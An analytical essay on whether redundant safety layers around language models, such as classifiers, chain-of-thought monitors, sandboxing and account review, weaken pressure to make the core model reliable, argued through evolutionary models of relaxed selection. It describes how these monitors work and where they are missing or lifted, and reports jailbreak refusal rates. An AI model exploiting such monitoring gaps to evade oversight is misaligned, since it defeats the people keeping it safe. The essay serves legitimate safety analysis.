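# Do redundant safety layers relax the pressure to make the underlying AI model reliable? Relaxed selection as a model for defence in depth

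## The question and the four premises behind it

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting something with several barriers instead of a single strong one. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, traces the idea to military strategy, where a country might split its budget between intelligence, an army, an air force and alliances. Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do the same. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and surround it with filters, classifiers and monitors to catch what the training missed.

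In evolutionary theory, when a backup compensates for failures in some part of an organism, defects in that part do less harm. Natural selection then removes those defects less strictly, which biologists call relaxed selection, and the part tends to get worse over many generations. The question is whether something similar happens to a language model once a developer has surrounded it with safety layers.

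### One request through a deployed model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, describes such a set of layers in some detail. Suppose a user asks Astra, working as a coding agent, to find a flaw in server software and write a program that exploits it.

The message first goes through the input filter, a fast topical classifier that flags conversations touching on biology and chemistry or on computer security. The filter flags this message, so the system escalates it to a second, more careful model, a "safety reasoner", which compares Astra's response with a taxonomy of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk categories. In this design, the input filter sets how much scrutiny a conversation gets but blocks nothing itself.

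The next layer is Astra itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse disallowed requests, partly by exposing it to jailbreaks (prompts that people or other models write to get around a refusal). For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI can switch on a stricter refusal boundary, also trained into the model.

In higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers tracks the numerical activity inside the network while Astra writes its answer. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, a separate check examines the content, and the answer either stops or resumes.

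An agent also runs commands and opens files. Another monitor checks Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the working text a model produces before it answers) for signs that it is going beyond the user's instructions, and can pause or end the session. OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the work. Limits on permissions are a separate barrier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous generation, describes a policy on when a model operating a computer must ask the user to confirm a high-risk action. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists sandboxing (confining a model to a closed-off computing environment) among the measures that block its models inside the company.

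The last layer is review after the fact. OpenAI sends accounts that cross its risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and it can revoke their access. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI counts the model's safety training as one layer among the others. The argument from biology instead separates the core model, which is the language model with all its training, from the safety layers, which are all the mechanisms outside it that block, flag or limit what goes in or comes out. Anthropic's products show that this distinction is real. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is released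 to the public with classifiers that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations get Mythos with some of those blocks relaxed. When Fable's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. On such tasks the public product performs almost exactly like the older model, although its own weights have the strongest offensive abilities Anthropic had released at the time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models.

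### Core failures, misses and system failures

Three rates keep the core model and the whole system apart. The core failure rate, *p*, is the share of requests on which the core model fails when every external layer is off. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of those core failures that the layers let through. The system failure rate is the share of requests on which a failure reaches the world:

system failure rate = *p* × *m*

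The product is exact. It multiplies the chance of a failure by *m*, the chance that a given failure gets past the layers, and it holds whether or not the layers work independently. But *m* has to be estimated from the core model's actual failures. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fully saturate its test set of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, but this does not mean *m* is zero, because failures in use may look different from the test examples, and attackers search for ones that do. *m* may also change when the core model changes, especially if the core model and the layers share blind spots.

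If *p* = 1 in 1,000 and *m* = 1 in 100, the system failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the core model becomes ten times worse, so that *p* = 1 in 100, the system failure rate rises to 1 in 10,000. That is a real loss, but the system still looks ten times safer than the original core model did without layers. The core model would have to become 100 times worse (a factor of 1/*m*) before that advantage disappeared. If the core model becomes ten times worse while the developer makes the layers ten times better, the system failure rate stays at 1 in 100,000.

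| Situation | *p* | *m* | Core failures per million requests | Failures that reach the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original core model, layers off | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original core model, layers on | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Core model ten times worse, same layers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Core model ten times worse, layers ten times better | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
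| Core model ten times worse, layers off | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Someone who watched only the last column could not tell the second row from the fourth.

In practice, *p* varies enormously with the kind of request. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results automatically. It forecast that, in ordinary traffic with the safety layers off, about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy and about 70 in 100,000 its policy on sexual content. On a fixed set of jailbreaks aimed at high-risk biology, also with the layers off, the same model refused only 5.8% of the time, which puts *p* above 94 in 100. A low score was to be expected, because OpenAI had those prompts generated to defeat its earlier models. Even so, the results show that a model has a different *p* for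 each population of requests, so a comparison between two models is informative only if the population stays the same.

### The argument from biology

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for some part of an organism, usually a protein. Cells occasionally make mistakes when they copy DNA, and a lasting change is called a mutation. Mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, so one that alters a working part is far more likely to damage it than to improve it. An organism's fitness is, roughly, the number of offspring it can expect to leave. Natural selection occurs when inherited differences affect fitness. Gene variants whose carriers leave more offspring spread, and those whose carriers leave fewer become rare. The quality of any part of an organism therefore reflects the balance between continual damage from mutation and the removal of that damage by selection.

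Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, uses cancer to show how protection upsets that balance. Healthy cells have brakes that stop them from dividing without limit, and damaged cells can destroy themselves. Suppose a new self-destruct mechanism evolves that detects cells whose brakes have failed. Losing a brake now matters less, so mutations that weaken the brakes spread more easily. If the organism's descendants lose the new mechanism many generations later, they will have poorer brakes than their ancestors had before it evolved. Frank calls this the paradox of robustness.

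It is a thought experiment, and Frank is candid that compelling biological examples are hard to find, since one would have to trace both the arrival of a protection and the later decline of the parts behind it. The best case he could find came from computer hard drives. He nevertheless holds that the logic covers "any system evolving with respect to performance". Whether a language model and its developer make up such a system is most of what is in dispute. Carried over to AI, the argument has four premises:

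1. Safety layers reduce the cost of a core failure.
2. The pressure that keeps the core model reliable depends on that cost.
3. Something makes the core model worse when the pressure falls.
4. The decay stays hidden until a layer fails or is absent.

The first premise looks the most likely to hold. If a failure that reaches the world does harm *C*, then a core failure does harm *C* without layers and, on average, *mC* with them, which is a hundredth as much in the example above. Caught failures add a little to that average, because some customer gets a refusal, a paused session or an answer from a weaker model. But OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps with barriers all along it. If that is right, a single slip by the core model does even less harm than *mC*.

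The analogy is weaker for the second premise. In an organism, the pressure to remove a defect automatically depends on the harm it does, because selection acts on the survival and reproduction of the whole animal. Selection therefore cannot act on a defect that the backup fully absorbs. A developer can still find such a defect by testing the model without the backup. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations on the core model without the system-level safeguards, to check that the model's "underlying behavior meets our safety bar". The pressure from such a test depends on where the bar is set, regardless of what the layers would have caught. But the people who set the bar know that the layers exist, and this could affect where they set it.

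On the third premise, nothing in a finished model corresponds to mutation. Its weights stay the same between requests, and the developer makes each new version deliberately. A decline in reliability would therefore need another cause, perhaps training for new abilities that weakens old refusals, or cuts to safety work. The argument for decay depends on the evidence for that cause.

The fourth premise is about how a decline in the model's reliability can be observed. A test with the safety layers off can reveal it if the test covers the right requests. Otherwise, the decline shows up where a layer is missing, and companies commonly sell these models with layers missing. OpenAI does not apply its monitor for misaligned actions to Astra in the Chat Completions API, an interface for outside programmers, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Some of Fable's blocks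 are deliberately lifted for Mythos customers.

### Absolute decay and forgone improvement

The claim that layers relax the pressure on the core model can mean two things. The first is *absolute decay*, in which *p* rises from one version to the next on the same requests. The second is *forgone improvement*, in which *p* falls, but by less than it would have if the developer had no layers to rely on. Forgone improvement does not need the third premise, because it can happen without any damage to the core model if the developer puts less effort into improving it.

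Absolute decay is the easier claim to test. GPT-5.6 Sol refused a set of biology jailbreaks 5.8% of the time, while Astra refused them 97.3% of the time. The prompts favour Astra because OpenAI aimed them at older models, but half came from an attacker not used to generate Astra's training data, and the gain is far too large to look like decay. Anthropic, however, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that the safety instructions Anthropic adds to each claude.ai conversation improved the result. The biological theory predicts this pattern of a weaker model helped by outside safeguards, but one release is not enough to show that the safeguards caused the weakness.

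Identifying forgone improvement requires comparing a developer with a hypothetical version of itself without safety layers. Astra's leap doesn't rule out forgone improvement, because OpenAI might have made that leap a generation earlier without classifiers. OpenAI might also have released nothing. Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class model from the general public until it judged its new safeguards strong enough, so without those safeguards it might have continued to withhold the model rather than make it more reliable.

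The pressure to be reliable reaches the core model through training and through the developer's spending. In training, an automatic process grades the model's outputs and adjusts its weights accordingly. If the grader receives the raw output, the layers don't affect the training signal, however good they are. The developer also decides how many people, how much computing power and how many weeks of delay to devote to making the core model reliable, and the people who make those decisions know exactly what the layers catch. The pressure can weaken in one channel but not the other, since a developer could keep grading as strictly as ever while paying for less safety training data to grade.

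OscarD's worry is about spending. He suggests that aligning a very capable AI with human intentions may seem so hard that most people in the field "don't really try" and build many smaller defensive layers instead. A commenter, zeshen, replied that there is no such trade-off in safety engineering, where engineers add barriers because no barrier is perfect, which doesn't justify building weaker ones. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so somebody has to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. If zeshen is right, the second premise fails for spending, because the money for protecting the core model isn't taken from the model itself. If OscarD is right, the premise holds wherever the core model and its safety layers compete for the same staff and computers, as they presumably do at companies that release a new flagship model every two or three months.

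## How selection weakens and mutations accumulate behind a protective layer

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread and disappear, provides an exact form of the claim that protected parts decay. The simplest version needs only two numbers, how often mutation damages a gene and how much that damage harms the organism.

### The balance between mutation and selection

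The model assumes a very large population of haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Some copies of a particular gene work and others are defective. An organism with a working copy has fitness 1, and one with a defective copy has fitness 1 − *s*, so *s* is the fraction by which the defect reduces its number of offspring. In every generation, mutation turns a fraction *u* of the working copies into defective ones. Mutations that repair a defective copy are so much rarer that the model omits them.

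Let *q* be the share of the population with a defective copy, so that the average fitness is 1 − *sq*. To get the share of working copies in the next generation, multiply the present share by the fraction that escapes mutation and divide by the average fitness, since only an organism's offspring relative to everyone else's matter:

next share of working copies = (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *sq*)

The share stops changing when 1 − *u* equals 1 − *sq*, which gives

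*q* = *u*/*s*

This is mutation-selection balance, where defective copies arise as fast as selection removes them. The mutation load is the reduction in the population's average fitness caused by harmful mutations, here *sq*. At the balance, it equals *u*, whatever the value of *s*.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published this result in a 1937 paper, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He worked mainly with diploid organisms, which have two copies of each gene. Suppose each copy has a one in a million chance of mutating, and a single defective copy is enough to do harm. At equilibrium, about 2 individuals in a million have the defect if it is lethal, and about 2 in a thousand have it if it reduces fitness by a thousandth. The population loses the same 2 parts in a million of its fitness either way, which is twice the mutation rate because each individual has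 two copies that can mutate. A mild defect does less harm to each carrier but stays in the population longer. If it reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, it lasts about 1/*s* generations on average, so every new mutation does the same total harm before it disappears.

Haldane limited his result to defects that reduce fitness enough to stay rare. In the haploid model, if the fitness loss *s* is smaller than the mutation rate *u*, selection can't remove the defect as fast as mutation creates it, and the working copy eventually disappears.

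A load of *u* is tiny for one gene, but organisms have thousands of genes. *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* gives the result for a whole genome. If *U* is the total rate of harmful mutation and the genes affect fitness independently, average fitness settles near *e*^(−*U*), again regardless of how harmful each mutation is. Haldane estimated the loss of fitness in fruit flies at about 4%.

### Adding a layer and taking it away

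If the organisms acquire a layer that lets through only a fraction *m* of the harm, a defective copy reduces fitness by *ms* instead of *s*. The defect is at first as common as before, so the load immediately falls from *u* to *mu*. But selection now removes defective copies more slowly than mutation produces them, so their share rises until the two rates match again, at *u*/(*ms*). The load is then back to *ms* × *u*/(*ms*) = *u*, and the layer's whole benefit is gone. If the layer then disappears, each defective copy reduces fitness by *s* again while their share is still *u*/(*ms*), so the load jumps to *u*/*m*.

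This example uses *u* = 0.00001, *s* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.1. The last column of the table applies the same values to 10,000 independent genes behind one shared layer.

| Stage | Share with the defect | Cost to a carrier | Load from one gene | Fitness lost over 10,000 genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 9.5% |
| Just after it appears | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.0% |
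| New equilibrium | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 9.5% |
| Just after it disappears | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 63% |

The share with the defect corresponds to an AI model's core failure rate, and *m* to the miss rate of its safety layers. The organism performs as well in the third row as in the first, although the gene the layer protects is ten times as likely to be defective. Pascoal, Shimadzu and colleagues (2023), in *Parental care results in a greater mutation load*, found signs of the same hidden defects in burying beetles. When inbred without parental care, beetles whose ancestors had evolved with care died out sooner than those whose ancestors had evolved without it.

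The layer's benefit disappears slowly. Just after the layer appears, mutation adds about ten defective copies per million organisms in each generation, while selection removes about one. At that rate, the share of defective copies would reach its new level in roughly 1/(*ms*), or 1,000 generations, but the rise slows because selection removes more copies as they become more common. The rise is about 63% complete after 1,000 generations and 95% after 3,000. Recovery after the layer disappears is ten times faster, on the order of 1/*s*, or 100 generations.

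The load doesn't always return to *u*, because a defect cannot spread to more than the whole population. If the layer let through only one part in 10,000 of the harm, *ms* would be 0.000001, a tenth of the mutation rate. Every organism would eventually carry the defect, and the load would settle at 0.000001, so the population would keep nine-tenths of the original gain. But if the layer then failed, every organism would lose 1% of its fitness.

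A diploid organism's second copy of a gene is a natural protective layer. If one working copy is enough, a defect harms only individuals that inherit two bad copies. With a mutation rate of one in a million, a lethal defect reaches about 1 in 1,000 gene copies if the second copy hides it completely, compared with 1 in a million if it is never hidden. But if a single bad copy reduces its carrier's fitness by just 1%, the equilibrium frequency falls to 1 in 10,000. According to *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*, side effects of this kind in people with one bad copy are the main influence on how common such defects are in humans. Protection that looks complete can therefore leave much of the selection in place.

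### Drift and the limit of selection

The account so far assumes a population so large that chance has no effect. In a real population, some organisms leave more offspring than others by chance, so the shares of gene variants change randomly from one generation to the next. Biologists call this random genetic drift. Its strength depends on the effective population size, *N*e, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. *N*e is usually far below the number of breeding individuals. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) gives a range for *N*e from about 100,000 for multicellular organisms to about a billion for bacteria.

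Selection can act on a defect only if it reduces fitness by more than roughly 1/*N*e, or half that in diploids. Below this threshold, chance has more effect than selection, and a harmful variant spreads about as easily as a harmless one. A protective layer can push a defect below the threshold. In a species with an *N*e of 100,000, a defect that reduces fitness by 1 part in 10,000 is at ten times the threshold, so selection tends to remove it. Behind a layer that lets through a hundredth of the harm, the reduction falls to one in a million, a tenth of the threshold. In a bacterium with an *N*e of a billion, that smaller reduction would still be a thousand times the threshold.

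A defect below the threshold can spread to the whole population by chance. In a haploid population of *N* organisms, about *Nu* new defective copies arise per generation, and each has a 1/*N* chance of eventually replacing all the others. The population size cancels out, so a takeover begins about once every 1/*u* generations. With *u* = 0.00001, that is once every 100,000 generations, much longer than the 1,000 in the earlier example. But the damage is harder to undo, because if the layer disappears, there are no working copies for selection to favour, and recovery requires a rare mutation that repairs the gene or makes up for its loss.

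Biologists create these conditions in mutation-accumulation experiments. They divide a stock of organisms into many lines and start each generation of a line from one randomly chosen individual or pair. With *N*e close to one, the threshold is so high that almost any mutation can persist unless it kills or sterilises its carrier. The experimenters then compare the lines with their ancestors or sequence their genomes to count the mutations. These experiments weaken selection by shrinking the population, while a protective layer weakens it by reducing the harm a mutation does. The threshold depends on the product of the two, *N*e × *ms*, so a hundredfold cut in either has much the same effect. The experiments show that damage builds up when selection stops, but not that any particular layer weakens selection enough for this to happen.

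Drift also limits how good a part can become, a limit called the drift barrier. Michael Lynch's 2012 slides, *Drift, Mutation Pressure, and the Origins of Complex Cellular Features*, illustrate this with a series of successively better gene variants. Fitness at step *n* is 1 − *e*^(−0.1*n*), so each step adds less than the last. Selection can preserve only gains larger than roughly 1/*N*e, which rules out improvements beyond about step 70 in a population of 10,000, or about step 115 in a population of a million.

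The best evidence for the barrier comes from mutation rates, which depend on how accurately cells copy their DNA. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) argue that selection keeps improving this accuracy until drift stops it. If so, mutation rates should be lowest in species with the largest effective populations. The Temple University seminar abstract *Mutation, Drift, and the Origin of Subcellular Features* reports this pattern from sequenced mutation-accumulation lines, with rates that differ 1,000-fold across the tree of life.

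### Why the gains from a second layer may not last

According to Lynch's slides, a cell can break the drift barrier by adding another layer of protection, but often only for a while.

Suppose every error in some cellular process is fatal, so the loss of fitness equals the error rate, and suppose the drift threshold is one in a million. Selection improves the process until its error rate is about one in a million, and then the process stops improving. Now add a proofreading layer that misses 1 error in 100. The total error rate falls to 1 in 100 million. A mutation that makes the original process ten times more error-prone raises the total to 1 in 10 million. The added loss of fitness is far below the threshold, so selection cannot remove the mutation. The same is true of a mutation that makes the proofreading layer miss ten times as many errors.

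Since most mutations do damage, both parts deteriorate until the total is back near one in a million and further damage reduces fitness enough for selection to stop it. Lynch's slides plot this over 100 million generations. Overall performance improves rapidly, then returns to where it started as both layers gradually decline. He connects the result to Frank's paradox of robustness and concludes that "nothing is gained in the long run", while the more complex system has become more sensitive to harmful mutations.

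In Haldane's arithmetic, the layer stays fixed and only the part behind it decays. In Lynch's model, selection constrains only the product of the two error rates, so each rate can drift. A combined error rate of one in a million could mean that the process fails 1 time in 1,000 and proofreading misses 1 error in 1,000, or that proofreading has disappeared and the process alone fails one time in a million, as it did originally. The model therefore predicts the error rate of the whole system better than that of any one part. Selection for parts that use fewer resources, which Frank models in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (2007), can push the decline towards the part that takes more resources to maintain.

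Lynch cites chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold, as supporting evidence. In the bacterium *E. coli*, genes for proteins that regularly rely on the chaperone GroEL contain fewer of the codons (three-letter stretches of DNA) that cells translate most accurately than genes for proteins that use it only occasionally. This would be expected if GroEL had relaxed selection for accuracy. But proteins that were already error-prone may instead have come to depend on GroEL.

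A similar idea about how cells copy genes into RNA has lost support. According to *Random genetic drift sets an upper limit on mRNA splicing accuracy*, models predict that in very large populations, selection makes individual genes tolerant of copying errors, which relaxes the pressure on the copying machinery they share. Biologists used this to explain why bacteria seemed to make about ten times as many errors as more complex organisms. But Li, Baehr and colleagues found in *A Narrow Range of Transcript-error Rates Across the Tree of Life* that error rates vary little between species, so there may be little difference to explain.

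The layer doesn't always decay along with the part it protects. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* describes a computer simulation of developing embryos whose cells could correct some of the defects in the body plan that their genes specified. These corrections hid the defects from selection, so the pressure to improve the body-plan genes fell while the pressure to improve the cells' corrective abilities rose. Populations then improved largely through better correction. The result probably differs from that of Lynch's model because his starts with a system already at the drift barrier. Further from the barrier, improving the layer still brings gains large enough for selection to preserve.

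### What happens to duplicate genes

Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident and end up with two identical versions. Each can act as a full backup for the other. A mutation that destroys one copy doesn't reduce fitness as long as the other works, so it falls below the drift threshold in a population of any size.

Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, summarise what usually happens to two redundant copies of a gene. If one copy mutates faster, selection eliminates it. If both mutate at the same rate, one breaks first by chance and becomes a pseudogene, a stretch of DNA that resembles a gene but no longer works. The surviving copy then has no backup, so selection protects it as strictly as it protected the original gene. The organism therefore loses one copy but usually keeps the function. This loss takes longer in larger populations.

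A spare copy can also gain a new function before a mutation disables it, although the odds are poor. Krakauer and Nowak describe a model by the geneticist Bruce Walsh in which the probability depends on *S* and ρ. *S* is the strength of selection for the new function multiplied by four times the effective population size, and ρ is the ratio of useful mutations to disabling ones. When *S* is large, the probability is about ρ*S*/(1 + ρ*S*). If useful mutations are a thousandth as common as disabling ones and *S* is 100, the copy has about a 9% chance of gaining the new function.

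Mutations usually inactivate duplicate genes, and experimenters have watched this happen. In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) evolved *E. coli* with duplicate copies of a fluorescent protein gene to see whether the extra copy would help new functions evolve. Mutations rapidly inactivated the duplicates, as Tomanek (2024) explains in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*.

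Yet many organisms have kept duplicate genes for a very long time. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, deleted genes one at a time and in pairs, then measured how fast the yeast grew. Many duplicates could still cover for each other about 100 million years after the duplication. In a rich growth medium, the researchers saw no sign that two copies did substantially better than the single ancestral gene, which counts against the idea that second copies survive because the cell benefits from making more of the protein. Their sample contained only duplicates that had survived, so it doesn't contradict the rule that most decay, but it does show that the simplest model is incomplete.

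Martin Nowak and colleagues worked out in 1997 what could keep both copies, and Krakauer and Nowak set out the conditions. In every case, the two copies must differ in some way, or the organism must need the backup often enough:

- **The worse copy mutates less often.** Selection keeps the better copy because it does the job better, and keeps the other because it is the more likely to survive intact.
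- **The backup has a job of its own.** Selection preserves it for that job, and it goes on covering for its partner as a side effect. This lasts if mutations that destroy only the backup ability are rarer than mutations that disable the partner.
- **Genes often fail during an organism's life.** A gene can be intact and still fail to do its job because something goes wrong in development. Selection keeps both copies if each mutates less often than the other fails in this way.

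Krakauer and Nowak compare the last of these with the duplicate flight systems in aircraft. Their condition for more than two copies shows how often a backup must be useful for selection to preserve it. Suppose each copy fails during development with probability *d* and breaks by mutation at rate *u*. The last of *n* copies makes a difference only when all the others fail, which happens with probability *d* to the power *n* − 1. Selection can preserve that copy only if this probability is greater than *u*. If *d* is 1 in 100 and *u* is one in a million, selection can keep three copies, because two fail together 1 time in 10,000. It can't keep a fourth, because the other three fail together only one time in a million, which is no more often than mutation breaks the fourth.

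### What the calculations assume

The models assume steady mutation, a stable layer, many generations and no foresight. Each of these makes a large difference to the result.

Without a steady supply of new mutations, the layer only slows the removal of existing defects and cannot make the protected part worse. With *s* = 0.01, selection would cut the share of organisms with a defect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 in about 230 generations. Behind the layer with *m* = 0.1, this would take about 2,300 generations. Similarly, an AI model would improve less than it would have without the layer, but it would not get worse.

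An unreliable layer also protects defects less than one might expect. Suppose the layer in the worked example were missing in one generation in ten. The average harm from a defect would nearly double, from 0.001 to 0.0019. The share of organisms with the defect would settle near 1 in 190 instead of 1 in 100, so occasional exposure would prevent almost half of the defects. A layer that kept improving would have the opposite effect, because the organism could keep performing well while the part behind the layer got steadily worse.

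Even with a stable layer, the share of defective copies in the worked example would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000 over the first 20 generations. If each release of a language model counts as one generation, a company that released a model every two months would need more than 160 years to reach 1,000 generations. Any comparable decline in AI would therefore require changes between versions to do far more damage than mutation does in a generation.

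Finally, unlike natural selection, a plant breeder can prepare for the protective layer to fail by growing some seedlings without pesticide each year and keeping seed only from those that stay healthy. The pesticide still protects the main crop, but it no longer determines which plants reproduce.

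## Why a protected part becomes cheaper, in organisms and in budgets

In Haldane's and Lynch's models, parts decay because mutation damages them, a process that usually takes thousands of generations. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks another process usually matters more. An organism uses resources to build and run a reliable part. Once a backup covers for that part, the extra reliability may not justify the resources it takes, and natural selection then favours a version that uses fewer resources and works less well.

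Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, recount an example from a talk Frank gave at the Santa Fe Institute. A cold-blooded animal needs proteins that work over a wide range of temperatures. A warm-blooded animal keeps its temperature nearly constant, so it gains little from proteins with that range. If a protein with a narrower range takes far fewer resources to make, selection will favour it.

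### A receptor and its delay

Frank's 2007 paper models this with a receptor, a protein that sends a signal into a cell when the right molecule binds to it. Wrong molecules sometimes bind and cause false signals, which the receptor can reduce by holding them more loosely. Right molecules detach at a rate of 1 and wrong ones at a rate of 1 + δ, so δ measures how well the receptor itself tells them apart. The cell can also delay signalling for a time τ after binding, which gives wrong molecules time to detach. A right molecule is still bound after the delay with probability *e*^(−τ), and a wrong one with probability *e*^(−(1+δ)τ).

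The receptor's discrimination, δ, plays the part of the core model's reliability, and the delay plays the part of a safety layer. Both have a cost. Sharper discrimination makes the receptor work less well in other ways, at a price set by *c*. A longer delay loses some of the right signals, much as a strict filter blocks some legitimate requests. If *b* stands for how common and how harmful wrong molecules are, fitness is

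*w* = *e*^(−*c*δ) × *e*^(−τ) × (1 − *b* *e*^(−(1+δ)τ))

The three factors are the cost of discrimination, the share of right signals that survive the delay, and the loss from false signals.

Frank then raises *b* and compares two cases. In the first, the delay stays at its best value for *b* = 1, so only the receptor can adapt. In the second, both can adapt. The table gives the best values when *c* = 0.1 and *b* rises from 1 to 10.

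| Situation | Discrimination δ | Delay τ | Wrong bindings that cause a signal | The same, tested with the original delay | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| *b* = 10, delay fixed | 8.8 | 0.40 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.22 |
| *b* = 10, delay free to change | 5.6 | 0.66 | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.26 |

An organism that can lengthen the delay ends up about 15% fitter than one that can't, and a smaller share of its wrong bindings causes signals. But its receptor is worse, and with the original delay would let through 3.6 times as many false signals as a receptor that adapted while the delay stayed fixed.

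Even so, the receptor in the last row is better than the one in the first. Frank defines maladaptation as a shortfall compared with what selection could have achieved without the buffer, so a receptor can improve and still be maladapted. In the same equation, the receptor gets worse in absolute terms if the buffer gets stronger while the environment stays the same. With *b* still at 1, doubling the delay reduces the best value of δ from 3.0 to 1.7. The result for an AI model would depend on whether the threats grow along with the layers. If attackers keep improving, a core model could get more reliable with every release and still fall short of what its developer would have built without classifiers.

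### Two routes to decay

According to Frank, a buffer can degrade the part it protects in two ways. It reduces the benefit of a good part, so selection favours designs that use fewer resources. It also weakens selection against harmful mutations, so more accumulate. He expects the first effect to dominate usually, because mutation is "a relatively weak force".

In the earlier haploid example, a defective gene copy reduced fitness by 1%, and a layer that let through a tenth of the harm allowed the defect to spread from 1 organism in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose the defective copy also takes fewer resources to run, which raises the organism's fitness by 0.2%. Without the layer, its carriers are still 0.8% worse off, so it stays rare. With the layer, the harm is only 0.1%, which is less than the benefit, so carriers have an advantage. With new mutations adding to its spread, the defective copy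 reaches half the population in about 4,500 generations and goes on to replace the working copy almost completely. In this model, the defective copy takes over whenever the benefit is greater than the harm that gets past the layer.

This route avoids two of the obstacles to applying the theory to AI. It works without a steady supply of random damage, which a finished model lacks, and without many generations, because a manager can compare costs and benefits in a single planning meeting. It does need reliability to be costly, and somebody or something to weigh that cost. Frank believes this happened in data storage, where engineers bought cheaper disk drives once a controller protected the data.

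The resources needed to maintain a trait may matter less inside a neural network. Millhouse and colleagues report that, in the discussion after Frank's talk, a participant pointed out that solutions in simulated evolution tend to persist once the system has learned them. Frank replied that demands on resources are more pervasive in biology, where an organism uses them to maintain every gene and make every protein. He also suggested that the paradox might apply to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, but the workshop report calls his proposals speculative. His point about resources suggests that the theory fits a developer's budget better than it fits training. A developer pays for every new round of safety data and testing, but a refusal that the weights already produce costs almost nothing to keep.

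Neither route determines whether the whole system ends up better or worse. In Lynch's model, the benefit of a new layer eventually disappears. Frank (2019), in *Evolutionary design of regulatory control. II*, got a different result. Frank simulated populations in which inherited settings control how well an organism returns to its target state after a disturbance. The organisms had no error correction, one feedback loop or two. With each extra loop, fitness depended less on the exact settings, and the population accumulated more inherited variation in them. But serious failures, which Frank defined as fitness more than 10% below the maximum, became rarer. Two loops almost completely cancelled the effect of strong disturbances.

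Those simulations tracked how variation builds up and left the economics of cheaper parts for later work. Frank wrote that no general theory explained how the gain from a protective layer balances against the decay of the parts it protects, though he suspected "some economic marginal law". For a developer with a budget, such a law is fairly easy to write down.

### Why the layer becomes hard to remove

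Frank argues that an organism comes to depend on an added layer. Evolution usually proceeds in small steps, and the organisms at each step have to be fit enough to survive. An organism that loses the layer still has the weak parts it inherited, so it does badly at once, and its descendants are likely to die out before those parts can become reliable again.

The earlier example with 10,000 genes behind one layer shows how this dependence grows. Just after the layer appears, losing it makes an organism about 9% less fit. Once the genes have decayed to their new equilibrium, losing it makes the organism 59% less fit. The layer is then much harder to give up, even though the population is no fitter than before the layer evolved.

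The same thing can happen even when the decayed parts take no fewer resources to make and maintain. RNA editing is an example from Frank's 2023 article. Cells make proteins from RNA copies of their genes, and in some organisms they first change certain letters in the copy from C to U. At those places, the gene can contain either of two DNA letters and still produce the same protein, so mutations can swap one for the other without harm. After enough of these swaps, a cell that stopped editing would make many faulty proteins.

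Frank expects the cycle to repeat, with new layers added over old ones and the parts underneath decaying further. He also says the comparison with engineering is limited, because engineers, unlike organisms, can discard a design and start again. An AI developer can likewise train a more reliable model whenever it is willing to pay for one.

A developer that wants to remove a classifier safely still has to improve the core model first, but that improvement prevents few additional failures while the classifier is running. Frank suggests that human institutions may show the same pattern as organisms, because they tend to change a little at a time.

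### The same reasoning in a developer's budget

A simple cost model shows how a developer might respond to a safety layer. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any published work. Suppose the developer chooses the core failure rate *p* to minimise its average cost per request:

cost = *p* × [*mh* + (1 − *m*)*r*] + *C*(*p*)

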